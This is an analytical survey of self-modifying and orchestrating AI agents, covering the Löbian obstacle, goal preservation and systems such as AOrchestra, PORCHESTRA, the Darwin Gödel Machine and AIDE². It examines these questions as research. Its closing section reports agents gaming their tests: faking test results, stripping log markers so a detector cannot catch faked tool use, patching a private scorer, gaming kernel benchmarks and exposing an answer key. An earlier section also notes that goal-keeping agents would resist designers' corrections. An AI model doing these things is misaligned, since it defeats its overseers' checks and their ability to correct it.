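In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff model self-modification as a decision to approve the construction of another, very similar agent. If that agent would approve a third like itself, and so on, the agents repeat like tiles on a floor. Each must prove that creating its successor will achieve the goal. Abram Demski, who has continued this work, defines the problem in *Seeking Collaborators* as determining when a "predecessor" will choose to modify a "successor". The two are usually the same agent at different times, but the definition doesn't require that.

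The equivalence is easiest to see in the notation that Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, use for an agent's action at time t:

aₜ = (ǎₜ, πₜ₊₁)

The first part, ǎₜ, is what the agent does to the world. The second, πₜ₊₁, is the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that the agent will use for its next decision. An agent that doesn't modify itself chooses its current policy again.

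Suppose the support desk's orchestrator contains a planner, the part that decides which components to use and which to order. On Tuesday the orchestrator could edit the planner's code, or it could order a new planner from an outside company and install it that night. If both options would leave the same program in charge on Wednesday morning, they count as the same action in the formalism, regardless of who wrote the code, whether the old planner is kept in an archive, or how the transaction is recorded in the accounts.

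One remaining difference is how precisely the agent specifies what it will get. In the model, the agent picks a policy by name, and a fixed rule turns the name into a policy, as a computer turns a program's text into behaviour. An order to a development service is much less precise. Thousands of different planners would satisfy "solve more cases at the same cost", and the orchestrator doesn't know which of them it will receive. Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent knows what its modifications will do, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step. However, the results of retraining one's own weights are no easier to predict than the results of an order, so this difference depends as much on how deep the change is as on who makes it.

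A separate test changes the formal model more than anything else on the list. If an evaluator outside the orchestrator's control can refuse the new planner, πₜ₊₁ is no longer part of the orchestrator's action. The orchestrator only requests a new planner, and the next policy also depends on the evaluator's answer. But if the orchestrator chooses the evaluator or can lower the pass mark, it is again choosing πₜ₊₁ itself.

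Having several suppliers helps less. The desk can compare three candidate planners and drop the worst, which protects it against one incompetent or dishonest builder. But the orchestrator still chooses among them, and three suppliers that adapt the same foundation model may well deliver planners with the same fault.

In all these models, the agent also has a goal that extends past its own replacement. An orchestrator that values nothing after its assignment ends has no reason to install a successor that shares its aims, or even a good one, so choosing well depends entirely on the evaluator. Many real orchestrators are probably between these cases, with assignments that end but records and instructions that carry over to the next one.

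### The Löbian obstacle

Proof is the best possible acceptance test for some components, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that it fails when an agent must approve a successor that reasons as the agent does.

Consider an orchestrator that acts only when it can prove, from some set of axioms and rules T, that an action is safe. Suppose it could install a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The orchestrator could argue that the successor's actions will be safe because the successor will act only if T proves the action safe, and whatever T proves is true. The successor hasn't found its proofs yet, so the orchestrator can't check them one at a time and needs the general claim that everything T proves is true. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) also locates the difficulty in this kind of general claim, since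 accepting one particular judgement of a second agent is much easier than affirming in advance every judgement it might make.

T cannot supply the middle step. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, Löb's theorem, from 1955, says that if T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for any sentence φ, it can already prove φ itself. So before the orchestrator can promise that a successor's proof of "it is safe to halve the number of test messages" would be trustworthy, it must be able to prove that sentence on its own. If T could prove the conditional for every φ, including "0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1 and be worthless. The case where φ is "0 = 1" is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

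A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic with a description of the desk, and let each later theory add the axiom that everything its predecessor proves is true. An orchestrator that uses T₅ can then approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. Each generation can prove less than its parent, and the line ends with the fifth successor, which uses T₀ and has no weaker theory in the sequence to hand on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline but regarded the underlying puzzle as only partly solved.

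Restricting the search to short proofs doesn't by itself avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem, because the theorem also has a bounded form. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies this form to programs that read each other's code. Such a program cooperates only if it finds a proof, below some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate. If the maximum length is large enough, two copies of the program both find the proof and cooperate without exchanging messages. So the theorem that rules out blanket trust also produces trust in particular cases. This is mildly worrying for a support desk, because running a builder and an evaluator as separate programs isn't enough to make them independent if they can inspect each other's code.

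The obstacle hardly matters for most ordered components, because their proofs concern specific claims about one program. A supplier could attach a proof that a translation program never opens a network connection, or that it always stops within two seconds, and a small fixed checker could verify it. (The supplier could not prove that the translations are good, but that is because nobody has an adequate formal definition of a good translation.) The obstacle appears when the component will itself approve other components based on proofs, as a replacement orchestrator would. Weaver avoids it by letting the second agent think but not act, which for a machine that edits itself could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. At the desk, a new planner could recommend components while an installer that no order can change decides whether to use them.

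### Replies to the obstacle

Some replies keep proof but change the logic or the setting. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agency in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent when agents reason about their own reasoning in this way. It offers two replacements that don't. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) changes the setting instead. It shows that certain proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves if they can first prove some convenient facts about their environment, and that causal graphs with a particular structure provide such facts, though an environment such as a customer support desk probably doesn't.

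The other group gives up certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this observation to derive basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. Under the paper's assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One of those assumptions, which no real system comes close to meeting, is logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

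*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* analyses an agent that is somewhat wrong about which action its future self will find best. The error adds directly to the final result, so if the misjudgement is worth at most 2 points of utility, self-modification can look better than staying the same by at most 2 points. However, the error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, and an orchestrator that replaces its planner every month may never know any planner well enough for that. Demski writes in *Seeking Collaborators* that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because the probabilistic results seem strong enough. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* aims only for something weaker still, approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

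Acceptance tests that don't require proof still face a logical limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that an automatic gate that must always answer yes or no to a proposed update cannot both accept every improvement and reject every other update. The proof constructs a candidate that runs the gate on its own code and is programmed to perform badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't remove this limit, and keeping the gate's code secret only makes such a candidate harder to find.

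A gate that accepts only updates with valid proofs, like the Gödel machine's, never approves a bad update as long as its axioms are true. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must also fail to approve infinitely many good updates.

In practice, developers limit the time for each test and the number of candidates, so a gate can test every candidate. The self-defeating candidate fails because running the gate takes longer than the test allows. The guarantee then covers only the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that shows how far that score can diverge from real performance. In a version with ten tasks, the first program solves all ten, but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. The gate approves five updates, each of which makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. The test score rises from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks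 the program can solve at any speed falls from 10 to 5. An occasional test with a longer time limit would have exposed the loss. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, since a person isn't a computable procedure, though people can also misjudge updates.

### Which goal judges the replacement

Even an orchestrator that can predict its successor perfectly needs a standard for judging it. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may change its utility function only if it proves that the change is better according to the old function. Everitt and colleagues asked what happens when an agent's designers are less careful, and compared three ways the agent could value the future.

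Suppose the desk receives 1,000 cases a week and the orchestrator's current goal is to solve as many as possible. It can keep its planner or install one of two replacements. Planner A has the same goal and solves more cases than the current planner. Planner B has learned from the desk's records to pursue a slightly different goal, closing cases, and it closes many that it hasn't solved. A week's utility is the share of cases that meet the goal, and each later week counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. A steady weekly utility of 0.7 is then worth 0.7 / (1 − 0.9), or 7.0, in total.

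| Choice | Solved per week | Closed per week | Value by the present goal | Value by the goal it would have afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old planner | 700 | 800 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Install planner A | 760 | 850 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Install planner B | 600 | 990 | 6.0 | 9.9 |

A is the best choice by the orchestrator's present goal, and B is worse than doing nothing, but B is easily the best by the goal the orchestrator would have afterwards. Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it judges its choices by the goal it would have afterwards, and they prove that such an agent can do no better than adopt a goal that every possible outcome satisfies completely. At the desk, a third planner that counted every week as perfect would score 10.0 without answering any customers.

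An "ignorant" agent judges outcomes by its present goal but predicts the future as if its current policy would stay in control whatever it installs. It therefore values all three choices at 7.0 and may pick planner B by accident. Only a "realistic" agent, which judges outcomes by its present goal and foresees how each successor will behave, reliably chooses A. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the original goal. Of the three kinds of agent, the old argument that intelligent agents will want to preserve their goals is therefore true only of the realistic one.

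The theorem assumes that the agent gets the successor it chose. But a development service might train on the desk's records and deliver something like B when the orchestrator ordered A. If the chance of this is 50%, placing the order is worth 6.8, which is less than the 7.0 from keeping the old planner. The order is worth placing only if the chance is below 37.5%. Suppose a separate test passes every planner like A and rejects nine in ten planners like B, and the old planner stays whenever a candidate fails. At the same 50% chance, the order is then worth 7.25. But a test that requires 900 closed cases a week would reject A and pass B, which would lower the order's value to 6.5, below the 6.8 it has with no test.

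An agent that keeps its goal can still tamper with the evidence that the goal has been met. Everitt and colleagues illustrate their results with an agent that plays chess through a text interface for a reward. A realistic version won't rewrite its goal to "always satisfied", because its future self would then stop winning games. But the theorem doesn't rule out the agent altering the chess program to report wins that never happened. Similarly, an orchestrator that has the goal of solving cases, and relies on a grading model to identify solved ones, could keep that goal and order a more generous grader.

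People who want to change the goal face the opposite problem. Suppose the company decides to spend less on refunds and chooses a planner that will solve 650 cases a week. This planner is worth 6.5 by the orchestrator's present goal, so a realistic orchestrator has the same kind of reason to resist it as it had to reject planner B. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their well-behaved agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a badly written first goal. Keeping successors correctable is therefore a separate requirement from making sure they keep the goal.

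## AOrchestra, an orchestrator that creates sub-agents during a task

The orchestrator in AOrchestra, a research system from February 2026, can do only two things: create a sub-agent and give it part of the task, or finish with an answer (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It can't search the web, run a command or edit a file, so all its work goes through sub-agents that it has just specified. It has far fewer options than an agent in the formal models, whose action can include choosing the program that will act in its place next.

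### Four items and two actions

An order in AOrchestra consists of four items:

Φ = (I, C, T, M)

I is the instruction, including what counts as success. C is the context, or background, given to the sub-agent. T is the set of tools the sub-agent may use, and M is the model that runs it. When the orchestrator issues Delegate(Φ), a program starts model M with tools T and gives it I and C. The sub-agent works for up to 50 steps, then returns a summary of its results, any files it has produced and any error messages. The orchestrator reads these and either orders another sub-agent or ends the task with Finish(y), where y is the answer. The orchestrator has ten attempts per task.

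At a support desk, the instruction might be to find out why a dishwasher stops halfway through its cycle. The context would be the customer's message, the only tool would be a search of the repair manuals, and the model would be a cheap one.

The same four items describe the orchestrator, whose tools are the two actions. But it can't give sub-agents a tool for delegating, so it can't create another orchestrator.

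Other systems work similarly. *SwarmBench* (2026) describes orchestrators that give each new sub-agent a role, a model, tools and context. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the commercial model Kimi K2.5 can create up to 100 sub-agents for a task, and its successor K2.6 up to 300.

### Counting hands on zodiac figures

One test question concerns a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art, named after that year's Chinese zodiac animal. It asks how many figures in a set of twelve zodiac animals have a visible hand. The orchestrator worked out that 2015 was the Year of the Ram and guessed the museum's catalogue numbers for the set. Its first sub-agent reported that those numbers belonged to unrelated works. In its second order, the orchestrator ruled out those numbers and suggested others, which led to the right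 set, twelve jade figures from the Qing dynasty.

The next few sub-agents failed to produce a count. The fifth ran out of time, but it had found that the snake's hands are hidden in its sleeves, and the orchestrator copied this into the sixth order. By the seventh order, the orchestrator suspected the answer was 11, and it used that order and two more to check whether any other animal had hidden hands, or paws that shouldn't count. Its tenth decision was to submit 11, which was correct. The whole task cost $3.06.

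All nine orders named the same model, and none specified tools. The sub-agents therefore differed only in their instructions and context, and creating each one was close to restarting the same agent with better notes. Context did make a difference, however, in a 50-question trial by Ruan and colleagues. Sub-agents solved 96% of the questions when the orchestrator selected their context, 84% when they received its whole history and 86% when they received only an instruction.

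The orchestrator creates a sub-agent in a moment and puts it to work without an acceptance test, then judges what it returns. This is reasonable for an agent that does one job and is then discarded, but it would be riskier for a component that handles a thousand cases.

### The scores, and who improves the orchestrator

The zodiac question comes from GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Ruan and colleagues used 165 of these questions, 70 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which are done in a Linux terminal, and 100 from SWE-Bench Verified, which require fixes to real software. They compared AOrchestra with ReAct, a single agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, and with three established agent programs: OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code.

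With Google's Gemini 3 Flash in every role, AOrchestra solved 80.0% of the GAIA questions, against 66.1% for OpenHands, the best of the others. It led by 52.9% to 34.3% on Terminal-Bench and by 82.0% to 64.0% on SWE-Bench. The lead was smaller with other models, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 doing the work mini-SWE-agent won on SWE-Bench, 84% to 76%. (The paper's headline gain of 16.28% appears once as a relative improvement and once as percentage points, and fits its own table of scores in neither sense.)

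AOrchestra also costs more, averaging 79 cents per GAIA question against 7 cents for ReAct with the same model. A rough way to check whether the extra spending explains the gain is to give the rivals three tries and count a task as solved if any try succeeds, although in practice someone would still have to recognize which try was right. By this measure, the best rival reached 72.7% on GAIA, still well short of AOrchestra's single try, but it nearly matched AOrchestra on Terminal-Bench with 51.4% and beat it on SWE-Bench with 85%.

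The researchers improved the orchestrator in two ways. In one, they recorded about 2,000 examples of Gemini 3 Flash orchestrating tasks and trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate them. Qwen3-8B's GAIA score as an orchestrator rose from 57.0% to 68.5%. The average cost nearly doubled, partly because the trained model made 56% more attempts. *E³-Orch* (2026) similarly trains the orchestrator and leaves the agents that carry out its instructions unchanged.

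The other method rewrote the orchestrator's instructions and left its weights unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read records of six tasks, revised the strategy in the instructions, and repeated this for five rounds, carrying the best version forward. When the orchestrator could choose among several models for its sub-agents, its score rose from 72.1% to 75.2% and the cost fell from 70 to 57 cents. The accuracy gain is five questions out of 165, which could easily be luck. The system still scored higher, at 80.0%, when every sub-agent used Gemini 3 Flash, so letting the orchestrator choose models saved money but did not improve accuracy.

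In this second method, the researchers started the process, chose the model that did the rewriting and set the number of rounds. The orchestrator had no action for requesting any of this. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, the researchers rather than the orchestrator choose the next policy. The method still somewhat resembles a closed loop, because one model proposes the changes and a model is separately prompted to compare the old strategy with the new.

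### PORCHESTRA: sub-agents that ask for changes

An AOrchestra sub-agent keeps the same goal and tools until it finishes or runs out of steps, even if its order turns out to be wrong. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a correction would still come in time. Suppose a problem arises at a random point in an assignment of H steps, and a correction helps only if it comes within δ steps of the problem. If the orchestrator can step in only at the end, it will be in time with probability δ/H, which is one in six for a 30-step assignment and a 5-step window.

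PORCHESTRA, a system that appeared in October 2026, lets a sub-agent pause at any point and ask for a change to its goal, context, tools or step budget. The request must describe the sub-agent's progress, propose a change and include the tool outputs that support it. The sub-agent can't change its own setup, so the orchestrator decides whether to revise the order or stop the sub-agent. After a revision, the same sub-agent continues with its memory intact.

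In one example, a sub-agent had to find Greenland's 2020 population as listed on Wikipedia on January 1, 2021. After 26 searches and page visits it had found only later figures, so it requested access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator gave it 15 more steps, a tool for running code and an example of how to query Wikipedia's revision history. The sub-agent then found the answer, 56,081, almost immediately.

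Goals can change in the same way. Another task was to book a cab only if a client confirmed a reservation within three minutes. As emails came in, the sub-agent asked three times what to do about them, and the orchestrator extended the sub-agent's task to include checking the client's reply and booking the cab. In AOrchestra's run of this task, two sub-agents in turn concluded that no confirmation had come, and the cab was never booked.

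Feng and colleagues also reran AOrchestra and competing systems, so we can compare two measurements of the same systems. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with Gemini 3 Flash. GAIA2 is a set of 128 office tasks in simulated applications, where messages can arrive while the agent is working.

| System | GAIA, February paper | GAIA, October paper | SWE-Bench, February paper | SWE-Bench, October paper | GAIA2, October paper |
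|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 49.1 | 69.1 | 64.0 | 53.0 | 46.9 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 58.2 | 75.2 | 56.0 | 75.0 | 29.7 |
| AOrchestra | 80.0 | 76.4 | 82.0 | 76.0 | 39.8 |
| PORCHESTRA | – | 78.2 | – | 77.0 | 53.9 |

AOrchestra's large lead over mini-SWE-agent on GAIA and SWE-Bench shrank to about one point in the October measurements, mostly because mini-SWE-agent scored much higher than before. An agent program's score depends heavily on how researchers set it up, and every team has more reason to tune its own program than a competitor's. The case for creating sub-agents on demand is therefore weaker than the February scores suggest. On GAIA2, AOrchestra did worse than a single ReAct agent.

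PORCHESTRA also beats AOrchestra by only three questions on GAIA and one repair on SWE-Bench. On GAIA2, where one would expect changes during the work to help, it leads by 18 tasks out of 128, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Removing the ability to revise goals lowered PORCHESTRA's GAIA2 score by 10.2 points, more than removing revisions to context, tools or budget. PORCHESTRA was also cheaper than AOrchestra on GAIA2, at roughly 10 cents a task compared with 17 when DeepSeek-V3.2 ran the sub-agents, because its sub-agents wasted fewer steps.

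The requests also help train the orchestrator. A frozen copy of the untrained orchestrator model reads each request and the events before it, and judges whether the orchestrator's earlier order was at fault. If so, it writes a hint, such as "include the crime rates already collected". Training then teaches the orchestrator to act, without seeing the hint, the way a frozen earlier version of it acts when given the hint. It also rewards decisions from successful tasks. For a small orchestrator that had already learned from examples, this training raised the GAIA score from 72.4% to 77.9% and the GAIA2 score from 43.8% to 49.2%.

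Sub-agents' complaints can thus affect the orchestrator's weights. If a sub-agent model regularly asked for more tools than it needed, and the judging model accepted its reasons, the next orchestrator might learn to give out tools more freely. The researchers run the training and can inspect the hints, but this bias could be hard to spot among thousands of reasonable requests.

### What remains after the task

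AOrchestra and PORCHESTRA can order changes only at the shallowest of the four depths. An order sets a sub-agent's instructions, context and tools. AOrchestra's orders also select a model, while PORCHESTRA adds a step budget and allows changes during the work. Neither system's orders can change the scaffold's code, a model's weights, the orchestrator or the benchmark's tests.

Within a task, the orchestrator makes nearly every decision, from whether something is missing to how to use what the new sub-agent finds. But it doesn't decide whether the final answer is right. GAIA compares the answer with a reference. When the orchestrator submits a repair, SWE-Bench runs its official tests, whose content the orchestrator doesn't control.

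Later orders within a task benefit from earlier ones, as when the note about the snake's sleeves narrowed the search, but the benefit ends with the task. AOrchestra's published prompt gives the orchestrator the question, the history of its subtasks, the available tools, the models' prices and the number of attempts left. It has no place for anything learned on previous tasks. If the next question were about the same jade figures, the orchestrator would have to find them again.

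The answer, any repaired files and the records of the run remain after the task ends. Researchers can train on those records, so an orchestrator's behaviour can influence its successor. But the orchestrator doesn't select the records, set the reward or start the training, and no weights change while either system is in use. These limits exist because the orchestrator's list of actions is short, and a developer could remove them by adding the wrong action. Feng and colleagues call for explicit limits on what revision requests can authorize, and for human oversight of consequential actions.

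### Assembling a component or having one developed

AOrchestra assembles its components from existing parts. Five tools and four models give 124 ways to combine a model with at least one tool, and any other differences between components come from the text they are given. Developing a component means producing a new part, such as code or trained weights. For example, a support desk could assemble a better Portuguese translator by adding a glossary to the instructions of a model it already has. If none of its models can follow Brazilian repair slang even with a glossary, it needs a development service to train one that can.

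A component's origin doesn't determine how long it lasts. The desk could keep the assembled translator for years, or train a model for one job and delete it. *WeAct* (2026) is close to the boundary between the two kinds of order. It trains separate adapters, which are small sets of add-on weights, for planning, searching and writing, and the agent then switches between them during a task. This changes the weights in use, but the agent is still assembling because it chooses among finished parts.

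The simplest way to make AOrchestra's loop last beyond one task would be to store its sub-agents in a library. In *AgentFactory*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built an orchestrator that writes its sub-agents as Python programs, saves the successful ones and rewrites them when they fail on later tasks. This develops the scaffold, though the orchestrator's own basic operations stay fixed. After 15 tasks, the researchers gave it 15 similar ones. With Claude Opus 4.6, the orchestrator wrote an average of 2,971 tokens (pieces of text) per task, compared with 7,022 for ReAct and 6,210 for an agent that kept written notes instead of programs. These figures exclude tokens written by the sub-agents' own models, so the total saving may be smaller.

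AgentFactory's orchestrator decides what to save, and it tests a rewritten sub-agent on the current task. A change that helps with that task could therefore break the sub-agent for earlier tasks, a kind of failure that regression tests are designed to catch.

*AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps numbered versions of each component and ties every test result to the version that produced it. Starting another worker from an unchanged definition doesn't count as a revision. Allowing revisions raised the score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, from 79.07% to 82.08%. But the agent that proposes a revision also judges it, and the researchers say their results don't show that the revision procedure itself improved.

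A model's weights can also change between tasks. *MetaClaw* (2026) describes a deployed agent that writes itself new instructions after failures and retrains its model while the user is away. A scheduler decides when to retrain, so this isn't quite an orchestrator ordering a new component.

AOrchestra would need a third action for that, which would let it order fine-tuning. PostTrainBench gives agents this kind of work. The order might specify a base model, training data, a budget and a pass mark, and the finished model would join the list from which the orchestrator picks M for its sub-agents. The list would have to be kept after the task ends, and someone would have to decide whether the orchestrator may set the pass mark. The orchestrator also has its own M, and it would be choosing its own successor if it could replace that model with a newly trained one without anyone else's approval.

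## The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE²: rewriting oneself and rewriting another agent

AOrchestra's orchestrator can't alter its own code, but two other research systems rewrite agents and keep the results for later rounds. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which appeared in May 2025, a coding agent edits its own scaffold. In AIDE², which the start-up Weco AI announced in July 2026, one agent edits another agent's scaffold. The systems also differ in models, tasks and budgets, but those differences matter less here. Neither system changes a model's weights.

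### A coding agent that edits a copy of itself

Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change helps. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test on programming tasks. They chose programming because changing an agent's scaffold is itself a programming job, so an agent that does better on the tests should also be better at rewriting itself. This is an assumption, and the tests don't directly measure how well an agent rewrites itself.

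The first agent was deliberately basic. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one that could only view or overwrite whole files. In each round, a selection program picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a feature it lacks and adds it to its code. The result is a new agent, while the old one stays in the archive unchanged. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

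Testing happens in stages to save money. Every new agent attempts 10 tasks, and those that can still edit code attempt 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software repairs, an agent attempts 140 more only if it has solved over 40% of its tasks so far and ranks among the top two in the archive.

Scores influence which agents have offspring. The chance that the selection program picks an agent is proportional to

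w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks that the agent solves and n is the number of its offspring that can edit code. An agent that solves 50% and has four such offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% and has none gets 0.12 × 1, or 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to come next. Giving weaker agents a turn paid off, because the line leading to the best agent twice passed through a version that scored below its own parent.

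After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. Its ancestors had added a tool that replaces one exact piece of text in a file, and makes no change if that text occurs more than once. They had also added a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose among them. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%.

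The Polyglot results show how much selection can exaggerate an improvement. The 24-point rise was on the 50 tasks the system used to compare its agents. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points, which is nearly a third smaller.

The gains also carried over unevenly to other models. Running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, where the system had tested its agents with OpenAI's o3-mini, the best agent scored only 1.2 points higher than the first after the switch to the same Claude model, 36.8% against 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements generalize across models, but the Polyglot result is weak evidence for that.

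### An agent that edits a research agent

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives code and a way of scoring it, such as a training script and the accuracy of the resulting model, and tries changes until its budget runs out. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent to make it better at this job. Because the research agent is in effect a development service, rewriting it belongs to the deepest of the four depths of change, even though only scaffold code changes.

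*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is Weco's full account of an eight-day run without human intervention. The first research agent, AIDE₀, was a stripped-down version of an earlier Weco tool and always built on its highest-scoring attempt. The outer agent was Weco's production tool, which the company's engineers had tuned over two years. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the research agents ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

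In each round, the outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then proposes a rewrite of the best version so far. The rewritten agent works through a fixed set of tasks, which involve training models, solving contest-style optimization problems and improving other agents' scaffolds. Each task has a fixed dollar budget, so a version can't win merely by spending more. As it works, the agent sees a public score, but its grade comes from private data:

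g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

Here r₁ through r_T are the private scores of the solutions that agent a submits for the T tasks. A rewrite replaces the current best version only if it gets a higher grade. The outer agent may rewrite how a research agent chooses among its own solutions, but the rule for choosing among research agents stays the same.

Seven of the outer agent's 99 proposed rewrites passed, in rounds 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the human-tuned agent's 0.749. In two further runs, two and four rewrites passed.

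The average accepted rewrite raised the grade by only 0.011, and Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise. If 20 rewrites had no effect and the random error in each grade had a standard deviation of 0.005, the best of them would still look about 0.009 better than it is, on average. Some of the seven accepted rewrites may therefore have scored higher by chance, which makes the results on tasks outside the loop more important. In the table, higher is better.

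| Benchmark | AIDE₀ | Version 47 | Version 85 | Human-tuned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

Version 85, the final one, beat AIDE₀ on all four benchmarks. Its lead over the human-tuned agent is clear only on ALE-Bench, where it scored 279 points higher, with standard errors of 9 and 35. The two agents tied on FML-Bench, and the lead on MLE-Bench is about one standard error. The weather result comes from one task with three attempts per agent, but it is striking because the selection tasks included nothing like it. Versions 47 and 85 found the same family of improvements to the forecasting model on every attempt, while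 the human-tuned agent came close at most once.

Version 85 rotates among five strategies, including "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite". Every five steps it also develops its best solution so far under a different strategy. AIDE₀ had put the full history of its attempts into nearly every prompt, and some of its runs ended early because the prompt no longer fit in the model's context window. Version 85 uses a short summary instead, which made a typical prompt about fifty times shorter on two of the benchmarks.

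Some of the new code does nothing. For example, one rule penalizes suspiciously high scores, but when Weco replayed it over the benchmark runs, it had never changed which solution the agent picked. Srikanth and colleagues admit that they can't tell which parts of the final agent matter, even though people can read every line of the scaffold.

### Gaming the measure

Self-improving programs inflated their own scores long before language models existed. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) describes EURISKO, a program from 1981 that wrote and rated its own rules of thumb. One rule earned almost the highest rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something.

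During long sessions in the Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out test results without running any tests, then treated them as proof that the code worked. Sakana AI, which developed the system with a university laboratory, lists this in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* as a case of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. It looks more like a mistake, since the false results mostly misled the agent itself and the benchmark's own tests still decided the score.

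Real gaming appeared when Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop the model from inventing test runs. The agent's code put special markers in its log whenever it used a tool. A separate check looked for these markers in the model's own writing, where they showed that the model had faked tool use. One agent actually reduced the faking and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the markers from its log despite instructions to leave them alone, so the check could no longer detect invented test runs.

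The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they saw more gaming when they didn't. Hiding it helped but wasn't enough, because the markers came from code that the agents could edit. The agents must not be able to change anything that supplies the evaluator's evidence either. At a support desk, hiding the grading model offers little protection if the orchestrator writes the case records that the model reads. In this experiment, people caught the cheating because the archive recorded every change. By score alone, the cheating agent would have ranked above the honest one.

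AIDE² decides which rewrites to keep by scoring them on data that the research agents never see. Across Weco's three runs, about a quarter of the rewrites that failed on this private score had beaten the best version on the public score. Many of these probably did so through luck or overfitting to the public data rather than cheating, but a loop that relied on the public score would have installed them.

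Weco also measured reward hacking on a kind of task that the loop had never used. The agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and they saw only how fast each kernel ran in isolation. Weco then used the kernels to train real models. It counted a kernel as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed in training or kept less than half of the speed-up.

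By this measure AIDE₀ gamed 55% of 38 cases, version 47 gamed 39% and version 85 gamed 32%. The human-tuned agent also gamed 39%, only three cases more than version 85. The measure also counts kernels that weren't written to game the test but don't work well elsewhere. The decline is still encouraging, because nothing in the private grade rewarded it directly. One possible cause is a line the outer agent added to every coding prompt, reminding the model that unseen data will decide its score. Weco hasn't tested which of the changes was responsible.

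It is less encouraging that code inside the agent could change how its private scorer behaved. The private scoring script for one task failed on all of its test cases whenever a single case failed. Version 85 includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues remark that AIDE² repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it, and the repair was probably correct.

The patch may also have raised the grade. Suppose a solution passes 19 of 20 test cases. If the script crashes, the solution may get no credit, but with the patch it gets credit for the 19. A loop that keeps whatever raises the grade will accept this patch, but it would also accept one that falsely gave credit for all 20. The good outcome therefore depended on what the outer agent happened to propose. Keeping the private data secret didn't protect the scoring code from tampering.

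Having one agent build another doesn't prevent gaming either. In *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Bhavsar describes an agent that, in a test called the Meta-Agent Challenge, had to build a solver for a task it couldn't solve honestly. It built one that exposed the answer key. According to the studies Bhavsar draws on, stronger models game tasks like this more often and more subtly.

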